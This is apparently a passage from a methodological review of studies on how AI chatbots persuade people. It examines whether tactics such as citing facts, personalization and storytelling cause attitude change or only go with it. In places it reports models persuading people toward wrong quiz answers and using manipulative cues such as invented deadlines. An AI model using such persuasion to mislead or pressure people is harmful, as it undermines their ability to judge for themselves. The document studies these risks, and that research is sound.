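The evidence against these tactics varies in strength. The prompt told the chatbot to be positive and respectful, so few conversations could have shown what anger does, and the lasso is less likely to select rare tactics. Calls to vote were also unlikely to go with large shifts, because the chatbot was supposed to direct them at supporters, who had little room to move. The result for storytelling is more informative, because the prompt asked for analogies, metaphors and a "powerful narrative", so stories were probably common enough for an association to appear.

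Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025. The gap between the two chatbots' audiences was about 10 points, more than three times as large as in the US, but personalization was no longer strongly correlated with attitude change. The researchers suggest that personalization may have mattered more in the US election, or that the US correlation was not causal. The second explanation is plausible because the Americans wrote the longest messages. People who explain their concerns at length give the chatbot more to respond to, and they may also be taking the conversation more seriously.

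### The referees' objections

An anonymous referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* objected that "Simply observing 'the AI used X strategy' is correlational" and asked for an experiment that randomized the strategies. Lin and colleagues responded by adding the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which banning facts reduced persuasion and banning personalization had no significant effect. Another referee noticed that the paper's emphasis had shifted as a result from personalization to facts. Of the three tactics that stood out in the US regression, using facts now had experimental support, personalization did not, and politeness remained untested.

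The referee who noticed the shift also pointed out that moving someone from 100 to 98 matters little, and suggested looking at which strategies appeared when people crossed the midpoint. Lin and colleagues replied with results on voting intentions, which moved by about two percentage points in the US, but they did not break these down by strategy. The strategies that go with crossing the midpoint could differ from those that go with larger average shifts. For example, one tactic might move many committed voters by two points while another moves a few undecided voters by twenty.

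Nai and Vargiu pointed out that the chatbot might have been polite and used evidence simply because the prompt told it to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". Lin and colleagues responded with another condition from the Polish experiment, in which the prompt gave no advice on how to persuade. The chatbots were still very polite, cited many facts and personalized their arguments. The only substantial difference was that they told fewer stories. The persuasive effect was 1.8 points smaller, but the difference was not significant (95 percent confidence interval from 6.3 points smaller to 2.7 points larger).

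This reply partly answers the objection, since these models do seem to argue politely and factually by default. It is weaker for personalization, because the pared-down prompt still included the participant's preferences and an instruction to tailor responses to them. And because the chatbots were apparently almost always polite, the regression cannot estimate the effect of rudeness.

Nai and Vargiu object that the 27 categories mix content with form. They counted five that seemed to concern civility: politeness, empathetic listening and, in reverse, name-calling, anger and pushiness. If civility goes with larger shifts, the lasso may assign the whole association to politeness and set the other four coefficients to zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that name-calling makes no difference. Averaging the five scores into one civility index would avoid this. The regression could then test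 whether people move further when a chatbot gives more evidence at the same level of civility.

### Conviction, personal stories and manipulative cues

A persuader's apparent certainty may matter as well as its arguments. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader, and earned money for correct answers. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, against 59.9 percent for the human persuaders. Claude's advantage was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and 10.3 when it argued for wrong ones.

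Liu and colleagues analyzed the persuaders' language and suggest that Claude may have done better because it expressed more conviction. This fits its larger advantage on wrong answers, since people may argue hesitantly for an answer they know is wrong. But the advantage may also have been smaller on correct answers because people chose the correct answer 85 percent of the time when a human argued for it, which left Claude little room to do better.

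Apart from the difference in conviction, Claude probably wrote faster, made fewer mistakes and knew more trivia than the humans. If a researcher pools their conversations, any feature of the text that distinguishes the two groups will correlate with success. Comparing confident humans with hesitant humans would be a better test of conviction, and telling Claude to hedge in a random half of its conversations would be better still. Claude's persuasiveness also declined during the quiz, while the humans' did not. If quiz takers learn to discount confident advice, conviction will correlate more strongly with persuasion in the early questions than in the later ones, and a single coefficient for the whole quiz won't show the change.

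In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) looked at individual turns instead of whole conversations. They recruited 266 people and assigned each a topic from a list of 50, such as whether schools should encourage GPS trackers for children. Some participants debated the topic with GPT-4o, which argued against their view, and a control group read a fixed statement. GPT-4.1 then compared each message with the same speaker's previous one and labelled it as a change toward agreement, a change toward disagreement or no change. It also labelled which of ten persuasion strategies appeared in the other side's message in between. Researchers can use such data to compare the same person's more and less receptive moments, which reduces the distortion from participants who are generally stubborn.

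Both the participants and the chatbot were most likely to change position in exchanges where participants told personal stories. Because the participants told the stories, this isn't evidence that a chatbot should tell them. Participants' opinions also changed little. On a five-point scale, the average change was 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with a chatbot that had personal information about the participant. With groups of about 80, those differences could be due to chance, and the figures count changes in either direction.

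The coding also calls for caution because GPT-4.1 labelled both the strategies and the changes of position from the same text, so one misreading can create an association. If it mistakes an anecdote for a softening of someone's view, stories will appear to change minds. Its strategy labels were 73.3 percent accurate in a human check, and one of the ten strategies, "donation information", is of little use in a debate about GPS trackers. Survey answers are a better outcome measure because they don't depend on GPT-4.1's coding.

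GPT-4o's own position moved by 1.2 points in the standard version and 1.5 in the personalized one, mostly toward the participant's. This complicates the analysis of tactics, because a chatbot that ends up partly agreeing with someone will probably score high on empathetic listening. If its concessions don't change that person's attitude, listening will look ineffective.

Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues did not consistently predict belief change, but manipulation could still work if chatbots use it mainly on people who resist. Suppose pressure, such as an invented deadline, adds 2 points to anyone's attitude change. A chatbot pressures 600 of 1,000 resistant people, who would otherwise move by 2 points, and 200 of 1,000 receptive people, who would otherwise move by 7. The people it pressured move by 5.25 points on average and the others by 5.33, so pressure appears to have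 no effect even though it worked on everyone. Adjusting for starting attitudes would help only as far as they predict who resists. Whether manipulation has no effect or its effect is hidden in this way, a low count of manipulative cues doesn't show that a model won't change people's beliefs.

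## Why an association between a tactic and a shift may not be an effect

A tactic that has no effect will look effective if the model uses it mainly on people whose attitudes would have shifted anyway.

### Participants shape what the model says

Suppose citing evidence has no effect. Of 2,000 participants, half are receptive and shift by 8 points, and half are resistant and shift by 2, whatever the model writes. Receptive people ask questions, which the model answers with evidence, so 80 percent of them receive some. Resistant people send short, dismissive replies, and only 40 percent of them receive any.

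| | Receptive people (shift 8) | Resistant people (shift 2) | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with evidence | 800 | 400 | 6.0 |
| Conversations without evidence | 200 | 600 | 3.5 |

The mean shift in conversations with evidence is (800 × 8 + 400 × 2) / 1,200 = 6.0 points. In conversations without evidence, it is (200 × 8 + 600 × 2) / 800 = 3.5. Evidence appears to add 2.5 points, but the whole difference arises because two thirds of the people who received evidence were receptive, compared with a quarter of those who did not.

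An analyst who knew which people were receptive could compare equally receptive people and would find no effect. In practice the analyst has at best a rough indicator, such as a question about open-mindedness before the chat. If that question classifies 80 percent of each group correctly, evidence still appears to add 1.9 points among people labeled receptive and 1.5 among people labeled resistant. Adjusting for a fairly good measure of receptiveness therefore removes less than a third of the false effect. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula for this leftover bias in medicine, where a patient's description of symptoms records only part of what a doctor would want to know before comparing treatments.

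Even when people are randomly assigned to a condition, an association between a tactic and a shift may not be an effect, because each person helps determine how much of the tactic they meet. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down, while the troll returns the first insult and the exchange escalates. A coder would give the therapist's transcript a low incivility score and the troll's a very high one, but the two people probably also differ in their trust in democratic institutions, the outcome in the example. The experiment still measures the effect of being assigned to the rude chatbot, but measuring the effect of incivility itself takes further assumptions.

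Something similar seems to have happened in the data from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. The conversations were about the minimum wage and about in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status, and participants reported their attitudes on a five-point scale. Each extra rating point for calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, was associated with 0.379 points more attitude change. Each extra point for argumentative framing (challenging or rebutting the user) was associated with 0.334 points less.

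If these coefficients were causal effects, they would be very large, since raising calls to action from the lowest rating to the highest would add about 1.5 points on a scale only 4 points long. More likely, a model suggests a petition once someone has changed their mind and keeps rebutting someone who hasn't. Chen and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and warn that strategies may follow participants' receptiveness. Lin and colleagues left out "address objections" for this reason, and its closest equivalent in Chen and colleagues' analysis has the largest negative coefficient.

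The coefficients barely changed when Chen and colleagues compared only conversations with the same model and the same prompt. This rules out the explanation that persuasive models simply use more calls to action. It also means the associations come from differences among people in the same condition, where participants have the most influence over what the model writes.

An analyst can check whether participants influence the tactics used on them. If people's pre-chat answers predict the tactic scores within a condition, participants are shaping the tactic. The analyst can also check the order of the messages, since a call to action that nearly always follows a sign of agreement is very unlikely to have caused that agreement. If a tactic is associated with larger shifts within conditions but not between them, differences among participants are a likely reason, because random assignment balances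 their temperaments across conditions.

Scoring just the model's opening message only partly solves the problem, because that message can still depend on what the participant told the researchers before the chat, as it could in the US election experiment.

### A warning that changed the conversation

Receptiveness is hard to study because researchers can seldom assign it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) came close to doing so in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which they instructed to argue truthfully for the consensus view among academic economists.

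Before the chat, a computer randomly chose one of four screens for each participant. The first was blank, and the second had a general caution that AI systems can be biased. The third had a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the participant opposed. The fourth had the strongest warning, which added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

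On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen and by 0.86 after the strongest warning about the chatbot's neutrality. That warning thus reduced the correction by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40), and the milder partisan warning reduced it by 23 percent.

DiGiuseppe and Robison then compared what the participants had written. GPT-5-mini compared transcripts in pairs and picked the one in which the participant argued more. Each of the 2,010 usable transcripts went through about 60 comparisons, and a statistical model turned the results into scores. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of losing interest or dismissing the chatbot, although GPT-5-mini measured dismissiveness less reliably because it was rare. This pattern fits the theory of motivated reasoning.

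GPT-4.1's prompt did not mention the warnings. It differed between participants only in the topic and the answer they had given, so any systematic difference between the groups in the model's messages must have come from what the participants wrote. The model presumably writes more rebuttals when participants raise more objections. An analyst who pooled the four groups and scored the model's messages for rebuttal would then find that rebuttals went with smaller corrections, partly because the warning had produced both.

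That last step is a prediction, because DiGiuseppe and Robison scored the participants' messages, not the model's tactics. They published the transcripts, so anyone can test it by scoring GPT-4.1's messages for a list of tactics and comparing the four groups. This would show which tactics' use varies most with the participant's mood.

The warning may have protected people's views by lowering their trust in the chatbot, with the extra arguing as a by-product, so the experiment does not establish that arguing back protected them. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Few persuasion experiments measure this suspicion. It could distort their results because it probably affects both how people talk to a chatbot and how much their views change.

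### Tactics that occur together

Chen and colleagues ran a separate regression for each strategy. This makes the results easy to read, but a strategy that does nothing can look effective if it tends to appear alongside one that works. Suppose validating people's feelings adds 3 points and asking them questions adds nothing. If the model validates feelings in 80 percent of conversations with questions and 30 percent of those without, questions will appear to add 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points.

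Putting both tactics into one regression removes the false effect if the coder scores both accurately and enough conversations contain one tactic without the other. An analyst can check the second condition by counting the conversations that contain only one of the two. If there are twelve among several thousand, the coefficients depend on those twelve. Another warning sign is a coefficient that shrinks sharply or changes sign when a second tactic is added.

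Unscored features are harder to deal with. A message with statistics may also be longer, more specific and more confident in tone, and Fresh and Shin emphasize that measured and unmeasured features come from the same text. An instruction to use evidence also changes several features at once. In Chen and colleagues' study, seven of the ten strategies were associated with larger shifts. All seven may be useful, or several may reflect one underlying quality, such as how closely the model's replies address what the person wrote.

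### Longer conversations contain more of everything

In the 2025 UK experiments, conversations ran from two to ten turns. Suppose that interested people stay for eight turns and bored people for three, and that the model makes three claims per turn. Interested people then read 24 claims and bored people read 9. If interested people move 6 points further only because they are interested, a regression will still estimate an effect of 6 / 15 = 0.4 points per claim. Stories, compliments and even commas would also appear to be effective, because longer conversations contain more of them.

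Counting the commas in the model's messages is a good way to test whether conversation length explains an association. Commas don't change people's minds, so if their number predicts attitude change, the length of the conversation is probably responsible. Length could then also explain why other counts, such as how often a tactic appears, predict attitude change.

Dividing each count by the number of messages helps, but it measures claims per message rather than the total a person read. Adjusting for length can also hide a real effect, for instance if an instruction persuades people by keeping them in the conversation. Fixing the number of rounds in advance, as Lin and colleagues did in the US and DiGiuseppe and Robison did with GPT-4.1, avoids the choice of whether to adjust, although messages can still vary in length.

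Research on crisis counselling shows how much of an apparently strong association can disappear. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) studied 4,861 volunteer counsellors who text with people in distress through Crisis Text Line. Conversations that came to a proper close averaged 28.4 messages, compared with 20.0 for those in which the person stopped replying. But a conversation that someone abandons is short by definition. Counsellors also wrote more positively in conversations that people later rated as helpful, perhaps because positivity helps, or perhaps because it is easier to be positive when someone's problems are more tractable. In the paper's simplest example, counsellors write "you're welcome" after someone has thanked them, so writing it more often would not make anyone more grateful.

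They studied counsellors' habits instead of single conversations, measuring each counsellor's habits in even-numbered conversations and outcomes in odd-numbered ones so that the same distressed person could not influence both. They then compared counsellors only within the same shift, because the platform assigned people to counsellors at random within shifts. The link between long conversations and proper endings shrank drastically when they measured habits and outcomes in separate conversations, and it was no longer statistically significant once they compared within shifts. The advantage of positive language came largely from circumstances. Counsellors who wrote longer messages or echoed people's words more closely still tended to get better ratings.

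Those results support giving more conversations to counsellors who write long messages, but telling other counsellors to write more might achieve nothing, because the ones who already do so may be better in other ways. The method also needs many counsellors. When every participant talks with one model under one instruction, there is in effect only one counsellor, so persuasion researchers can use the method only if they compare many models or instructions.

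### Tactics that hardly vary

Suppose that 2,000 people talk with a chatbot and that their final attitudes, adjusted for their starting attitudes, have a standard deviation of 10.5 points, about the same as in the US election experiment. If half of the conversations are polite, the estimated effect of politeness has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. If 98 percent are polite, only 40 conversations are not, and the margin of error is 3.3 points. Each chatbot in that experiment shifted attitudes by only about 1.4 points, so an analyst could fail to detect the effect of politeness even if it accounted for the entire shift.

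The 40 exceptions would probably also be odd conversations, such as ones where people swore at the model until its tone changed. Researchers can spot the problem before running a regression by counting how many conversations received each score, and afterwards by a wide confidence interval.

A narrow interval around zero excludes a strong association, which a wide one cannot do. Chen and colleagues' estimate for explicit sources and numbers was 0.007 points of attitude change per rating point, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.026, so sources and numbers were not strongly associated with larger shifts in those conversations. They could still have had an effect if the models cited more sources to sceptics who demanded proof.

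### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Researchers who study finished texts, such as advertisements and product reviews, have developed ways to separate the effect of one feature from that of everything around it. They define the effect of a tactic as the average difference between the attitude each reader would hold after reading a text with the tactic and the attitude they would hold after reading the same text without it. These two attitudes are the reader's potential outcomes. A researcher observes only one of them for any reader and has to estimate the other from people who read similar texts. The definition itself can be hard to apply, because removing a tactic such as evidence may leave an argument that no longer makes sense.

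Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, list four assumptions behind such estimates. Applied to persuasion, they are as follows.

- A reader's response depends only on the text that this reader saw, and the tactic comes in a single version. This is doubtful for a category like evidence, which covers both a trivial figure and a decisive study.
- Among texts that are alike in every other relevant way, the presence of the tactic is unrelated to how readers would have responded anyway.
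- The analyst's summary of the text preserves all those other relevant features.
- For every kind of text in the summary, some examples contain the tactic and others do not. Statisticians call this overlap.

The summary is usually an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text. Nobody can list every aspect of topic, tone and style that might matter, but an embedding captures many of them at once. It also captures the tactic. An analyst looking for two messages with nearly identical embeddings, one with statistics and one without, will not find them because the statistics make the embeddings differ. Embeddings that preserve more of the relevant information leave fewer comparable messages.

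Neubrander and colleagues prove a limit on how many can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could tell from the summary whether a text contains the tactic. For any threshold α below one half,

share of texts whose probability of containing the tactic lies between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

If a classifier can predict from the embedding whether a text uses evidence with 1 percent error, then at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 10 percent of the texts have a probability of using it between 0.1 and 0.9. For the other 90 percent or more, the embedding nearly determines whether the tactic is present, and the estimate relies on extrapolation. An analyst can check for this problem by training a classifier and testing it on new texts, where near-perfect accuracy is a warning sign.

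### Taking the tactic out of the summary

One way to separate an effect from an association is to generate suitable texts and then remove the tactic from their embeddings. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) start with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which match a recognizable idea such as insults or Marxism. They strengthen one feature while the model writes, a technique called steering, to produce versions of a reply with more or less of that idea.

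Steering is imprecise, so turning up one tactic can also change the position a reply takes. In one example, a model plays a council member replying to a resident who wants the city to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the reply supports the ban. When the insults feature is turned up slightly, the reply is still polite but raises objections to the ban, and when it is turned up further, the reply ridicules the resident. If readers preferred the first reply to the last, they might be reacting to the disagreement rather than the insults.

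Feldman and colleagues therefore adjust for the rest of the text with a residualized embedding. They predict each number in the embedding from whether the text contains much or little of the steered feature, then keep only the part that the prediction misses. A simpler variant deletes the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because steering tends to leave most of its traces there. They prove that the remaining error is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features still differ between the two groups of texts after adjustment, and L measures how strongly readers react to such differences. The bound shows what the method needs, but researchers cannot use it to certify a particular result because they cannot observe δ or L directly.

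Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts with three language models and computed artificial outcomes in which the true effect was 5. For features that responded well to steering, estimates that adjusted for the full embedding missed that value by about 4 on average. Using the residualized embedding instead reduced the error to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on which model wrote the texts. For features that responded badly, residualizing sometimes failed completely, with an average error of 379 for one model, while the simpler variant kept the average error at about 1 or less.

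The test is an easy one for the method. No person read the texts, and Feldman and colleagues computed the outcomes from the residualized embeddings, so nothing they had removed could affect an outcome. A simple comparison of group averages would probably have done well too.

Neubrander and colleagues argue that erasing every trace of the tactic goes too far, because confounders also predict the tactic. If messages about taxes contain more statistics than messages about abortion and also persuade more people, the topic is a confounder, and it helps predict which messages contain statistics. When an analyst erases everything that predicts statistics from a summary of the text, the summary no longer records the topic well enough to adjust for it. Residualizing seems vulnerable to this objection, though less so in Feldman and colleagues' own design, where each original text yields versions with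 a lot of the feature and versions with little of it, so the groups start out similar.

Their alternative is masking, which hides only the words that define the tactic. If the question is whether positive reviews sell products, they hide words like "loved" and "hated" before a model learns to summarize the text, and leave the words about books and films in place. They tested this on simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5:

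| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Comparing group averages | 0.110 |
| Erasing all linear traces of the tactic | 0.110 |
| Adjusting for the full text | 0.019 to 0.090 |
| Adjusting for the masked text | about 0.009 |

Erasing all the traces was no better than making no adjustment. Without masking, 99.98 percent of the documents had an estimated probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, so there was almost nothing to compare. Masking reduced that share to 1.7 percent.

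The results were less clear-cut with real language. Neubrander and colleagues used about 13,500 Amazon reviews and simulated whether readers bought the product. Masking reduced the error from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak, but only from 0.235 to 0.100 when it was strong, leaving more than 40 percent of the bias. They also applied the method to 8,000 real complaints about financial companies to test whether hedged language makes a timely response less likely. An unadjusted comparison showed a difference of 3.3 percentage points. Masking reduced it to 0.6 points, with an interval that included zero, but the true effect is unknown.

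Masking also requires a list of words that define the tactic. Numbers and the names of sources might work for evidence, but storytelling and responding to a person's concerns have no such vocabulary.

### What changes in a live dialogue

In all these tests, the text existed before anyone reacted to it, so a reader's temperament could not influence it as it can in a chat. Residualizing and masking change how an analyst summarizes a transcript, but they cannot add information the participant never revealed. For example, two people may type the same four-word reply, one because she is thinking it over and the other because he wants to finish the survey.

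The participant's replies are also difficult to adjust for. Suppose the model cites a study, the participant concedes a point, and the model cites a second study. The concession partly reflects how receptive the participant already was, so it is a confounder for the second study. It is also partly a result of the first study, so it is a mediator for that study. Adjusting for the concession removes some of the first study's effect from the estimate, but ignoring it attributes the effect of the participant's receptiveness to the second study. Embedding the whole transcript does not resolve this, because the embedding mixes replies from before and after each use of the tactic.

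Statistical methods for treatments given in steps adjust at each step only for what came earlier. They suit AI persuaders unusually well because a chatbot has only its prompt and the messages so far to respond to. A human canvasser can also react to a frown or a tone of voice that the transcript doesn't record. If a chatbot had the same prompt and the same conversation up to some point with two participants, chance alone would determine which of them received a statistic next.

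No two conversations stay identical for long, however, so the analyst has to group similar histories. Fresh and Shin list the effect of a message among similar conversational contexts as one possible estimate. This estimate again depends on a summary of the history that is detailed enough to capture how receptive the participant seems, but still leaves each group with some conversations in which the model used the tactic and some in which it did not.

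Researchers who control the chatbot can avoid that dependence by intervening in the conversation. At a randomly chosen turn, the model could draft one reply with evidence and one without, and a coin flip could decide which one the participant sees. Because the choice wouldn't depend on how receptive or stubborn a participant was, the two groups would have comparable histories. This experiment would measure the effect of including evidence in that one reply, including its influence on the rest of the conversation. Measuring the effect of using more evidence throughout would require a different experiment, which assigns different ways of arguing from the start.

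## Comparing experimental conditions by how many factual claims they produce

For most of the persuasive conversations in their 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a computer assign the model one of eight instructions beforehand, such as to rely on facts, tell stories or appeal to moral values. They then averaged the number of fact-checkable claims and participants' final attitudes for each instruction, to see whether the instructions that produced more claims also changed attitudes more.

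### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Receptive people tend to draw out more claims, but random assignment spreads these people about evenly across conditions, so they cannot explain why some conditions average more claims than others. Averaging within each condition also cancels most of the coder's random errors.

Coding errors that differ by condition do not cancel out. If a coder recognizes claims more easily in a dry, factual style than in a story, it will undercount claims in every storytelling conversation. The count can also depend partly on how people respond to a condition, since people may talk longer with a chatbot they enjoy, which leads it to make more claims. The most serious remaining problem is that an instruction changes more than the number of claims.

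### The correlation and the slope

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments had 42,357 different participants, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977. The first experiment had two rounds of conversations, so the study has four sets of conversations. Each set used eight instructions, which gives 32 pairs of averages.

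In the version accepted by *Science*, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.77 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.99). In the preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues posted in July 2025, it was 0.76 (0.05 to 0.99). In both versions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

The slope is precise but the correlation is very uncertain, apparently because the two statistical models treat repeated results from the same instruction differently. The model for the correlation estimates how the eight instructions vary, so an instruction that does unusually well in all four sets counts as one piece of evidence. The model for the slope has no term for the instruction and treats the 32 averages as separate pieces of evidence. If some instructions are consistently more persuasive across experiments for reasons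 unrelated to claims, the interval for the slope is too narrow.

The slope also differs between experiments. Fitting a straight line to the eight published averages in each set gives 0.40 and 0.42 points per claim for the two rounds of the first experiment, 0.38 for the second and 0.26 for the third (this reference's calculation). The third experiment has the most influence on the overall figure of 0.30 because its instructions varied most in how many claims they produced, with averages from 2 to 22. No instruction in the other sets averaged more than about 9. The third experiment's line may be flatter because each further claim adds less once a conversation already contains many.

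As a check on the coder, Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using participants' own ratings instead of claim counts. After the conversation, participants had rated their agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" from 0 to 100. Across instructions, the average rating correlated with persuasion at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00), so the result is unlikely to come from GPT-4o's way of counting. However, people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they learned something, so the rating could partly be a result of persuasion.

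### The two-stage regression

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized more than the eight instructions. Participants also talked with different models, with or without personalization, and some of the models had extra training in persuasion. To use all these conditions at once, the researchers ran a regression in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers predicted how many claims a conversation would contain from the experiment, the model, its training, the instruction and whether the model had information about the participant. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can capture the effects of combinations of these variables, such as one model making far more claims when told to use facts. They predicted the count for each conversation using only trees fitted to other conversations, so a talkative participant's own count could not affect the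 prediction for that participant. The prediction depended only on the assigned condition.

The second stage was a linear regression:

final attitude = a + b × predicted claims + c × starting attitude + experiment + error

To find out how much of the differences between conditions the predicted claims account for, the researchers compared the R² (the share of variance explained) of three regressions. The baseline left out the predicted claims. The upper bound added predictions from another random forest, which they had fitted directly to each condition's average attitude change. It approximates the most that anyone could explain by knowing the condition. The comparison amounts to

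share explained = (R² with predicted claims − baseline R²) / (upper-bound R² − baseline R²)

With invented values of 0.7000 for the baseline, 0.7044 with predicted claims and 0.7100 for the upper bound, the share is 0.0044 / 0.0100 = 44 percent. The study's actual estimate is also 44 percent. It rises to 75 percent among developer-trained models such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, which companies had already trained for conversation. The others were open-source models that the researchers themselves had trained to chat.

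In the invented example, predicted claims explain 44 percent of the differences between conditions but less than half a percent of the variance in people's final attitudes. The real proportions are similar. In the second round of the first experiment, the published standard errors imply that final attitudes had a standard deviation of about 16 points among people with the same instruction and the same starting attitude. The averages for the eight instructions had a standard deviation of about 1 point. By this reference's own calculation, the instruction accounted for about 0.4 percent of the variance in that round and about 1.5 percent in the third experiment. Even if claims explained every difference between the instructions, knowing a chatbot's instruction would barely help predict whether a particular person changed their mind.

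The 75 percent figure also depends on which models were compared, and a different selection would change it even if each claim had the same effect. The open-source models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and the smallest barely persuaded anyone. Some of the differences in persuasiveness among them probably reflect how well they could hold a conversation, so the number of claims would explain a smaller share.

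### Claims in the comparison with human experts

In their 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues related the number of factual claims to persuasion across 13 conditions. Four were groups of human persuaders: ordinary Prolific workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters, and the same debaters after coaching. The rest were AI models, including some that had to send short messages at human speed. The researchers used a logarithmic scale for the number of claims, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The fitted line had an R² of 0.89.

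The fit was about equally good within the human groups (0.89) and within the AI conditions (0.90), so the overall result is not due only to AI being both wordier and more persuasive. But the human figure is based on just four points, which would fit a line that well about 6 percent of the time even if claims and persuasion were unrelated.

The 0.89 is not directly comparable with the 44 percent from the earlier study. It covers a much wider range of claims per conversation, from about 3 for the elite debaters to about 37 for unrestricted AI. It also describes how closely 13 averages follow a curve, whereas the 44 percent comes from a regression on individual participants across many more conditions.

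Coaching provides a small test of the curve. AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the elite debaters and made about twelve times as many claims, or about 1.3 points for each doubling of claims. In the coaching sessions, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching raised the number of claims they made by 54 percent, which at 1.3 points per doubling should have made them about 0.8 points more persuasive. The actual gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which is consistent with both the prediction and no gain.

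Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the number of claims could account for AI's advantage over humans, which ranged from 4.6 points over elite debaters to 8.2 over ordinary Prolific workers. They predicted final attitudes from the logarithm of the number of claims and whether the persuader was a human or an AI, adjusting for starting attitude and issue. The coefficient for human persuaders was −0.9 points (−3.0 to 1.1) without the slowed AI and +1.4 (−0.1 to 3.0) with it. Neither is distinguishable from zero, so AI has no clear advantage after adjusting for the number of claims. However, the first interval is compatible with an AI advantage of up to 3 points that the number of claims doesn't explain.

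This regression is weaker evidence than the comparison of conditions, even though it uses far more data. It uses the number of claims in each conversation, which participants again influence, so it may attribute an advantage to the number of claims when the advantage has other causes. It also compares humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, although few human conversations can have contained close to 37 claims. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the logarithmic curve has the right shape between the two groups.

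The human groups also differ from each other more than the eight chatbot instructions do. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with a debater or an ordinary Prolific worker, but the debaters had years of practice, paid time to research the issues and larger bonuses. They would probably have been more persuasive even if both groups had made the same number of claims.

### When the slope measures the effect of a claim

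The slope of 0.30 is the effect of an additional claim if the conditions influence attitudes only by changing the number of claims. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction. They rely on it when they treat a lottery or a change in the law as a natural experiment, and it is usually the weakest part of those studies too.

The assumption matters because a condition's persuasive effect has two parts:

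persuasive effect = β × number of claims + effect of everything else the condition changes

Here β is the effect of one more claim. A regression across conditions estimates

slope = β + (covariance of claims with everything else) / (variance of claims)

If nothing else changes, the second term is zero and the slope equals β. The second term is also zero if the other changes are unrelated to the number of claims, so that they help some high-claim conditions and hurt others. But if an instruction adds 10 claims and 3 points of attitude change, and 2 of those points come from clearer explanations, the slope will be 0.3 points per claim when the true effect is 0.1.

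The wording of the instructions makes such side effects likely. The information instruction also included directions to use analogies, correct common misconceptions and build a logical case. Under the deep canvassing instruction, the model was to start with open-ended questions and offer evidence only once it understood the person's view. In a conversation of about seven turns, that leaves less time for argument of any kind, which would lower both the number of claims and the persuasive effect even if the claims themselves did not persuade anyone.

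If conditions affect attitudes only through the number of claims they produce, and each claim has about the same effect, every comparison should show roughly 0.30 points per additional claim. The table compares this prediction with published numbers for five comparisons from the second and third experiments. The expected values are this reference's own calculations. The comparisons between models exclude conversations with the information instruction.

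| Comparison | Additional claims | Expected points at 0.30 per claim | Observed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source models with reward modelling, against the same models without it | 1.15 | 0.35 | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 6.46 | 1.94 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4.5, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 5.34 | 1.60 | 1.99 |
| Grok-3, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 10.10 | 3.03 | 0.49 |
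| Instruction to stress social norms, against simply being as persuasive as possible | 7.62 | 2.29 | −0.91 |

Only the GPT-4.5 result is close to what the slope predicts. In the other four rows, the gap between expected and observed points is more than three times its standard error, even allowing for uncertainty in the slope. Grok-3 made the most claims of any model in the third experiment but was hardly more persuasive than the old GPT-4o, which made the fewest. The instruction about social norms nearly tripled the number of claims but slightly reduced persuasion.

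The conditions must therefore affect attitudes in other ways too, or some claims must change attitudes far more than others. The slope of 0.30 could still be close to the average effect of a claim, because the errors in the table go in both directions, but they won't necessarily cancel.

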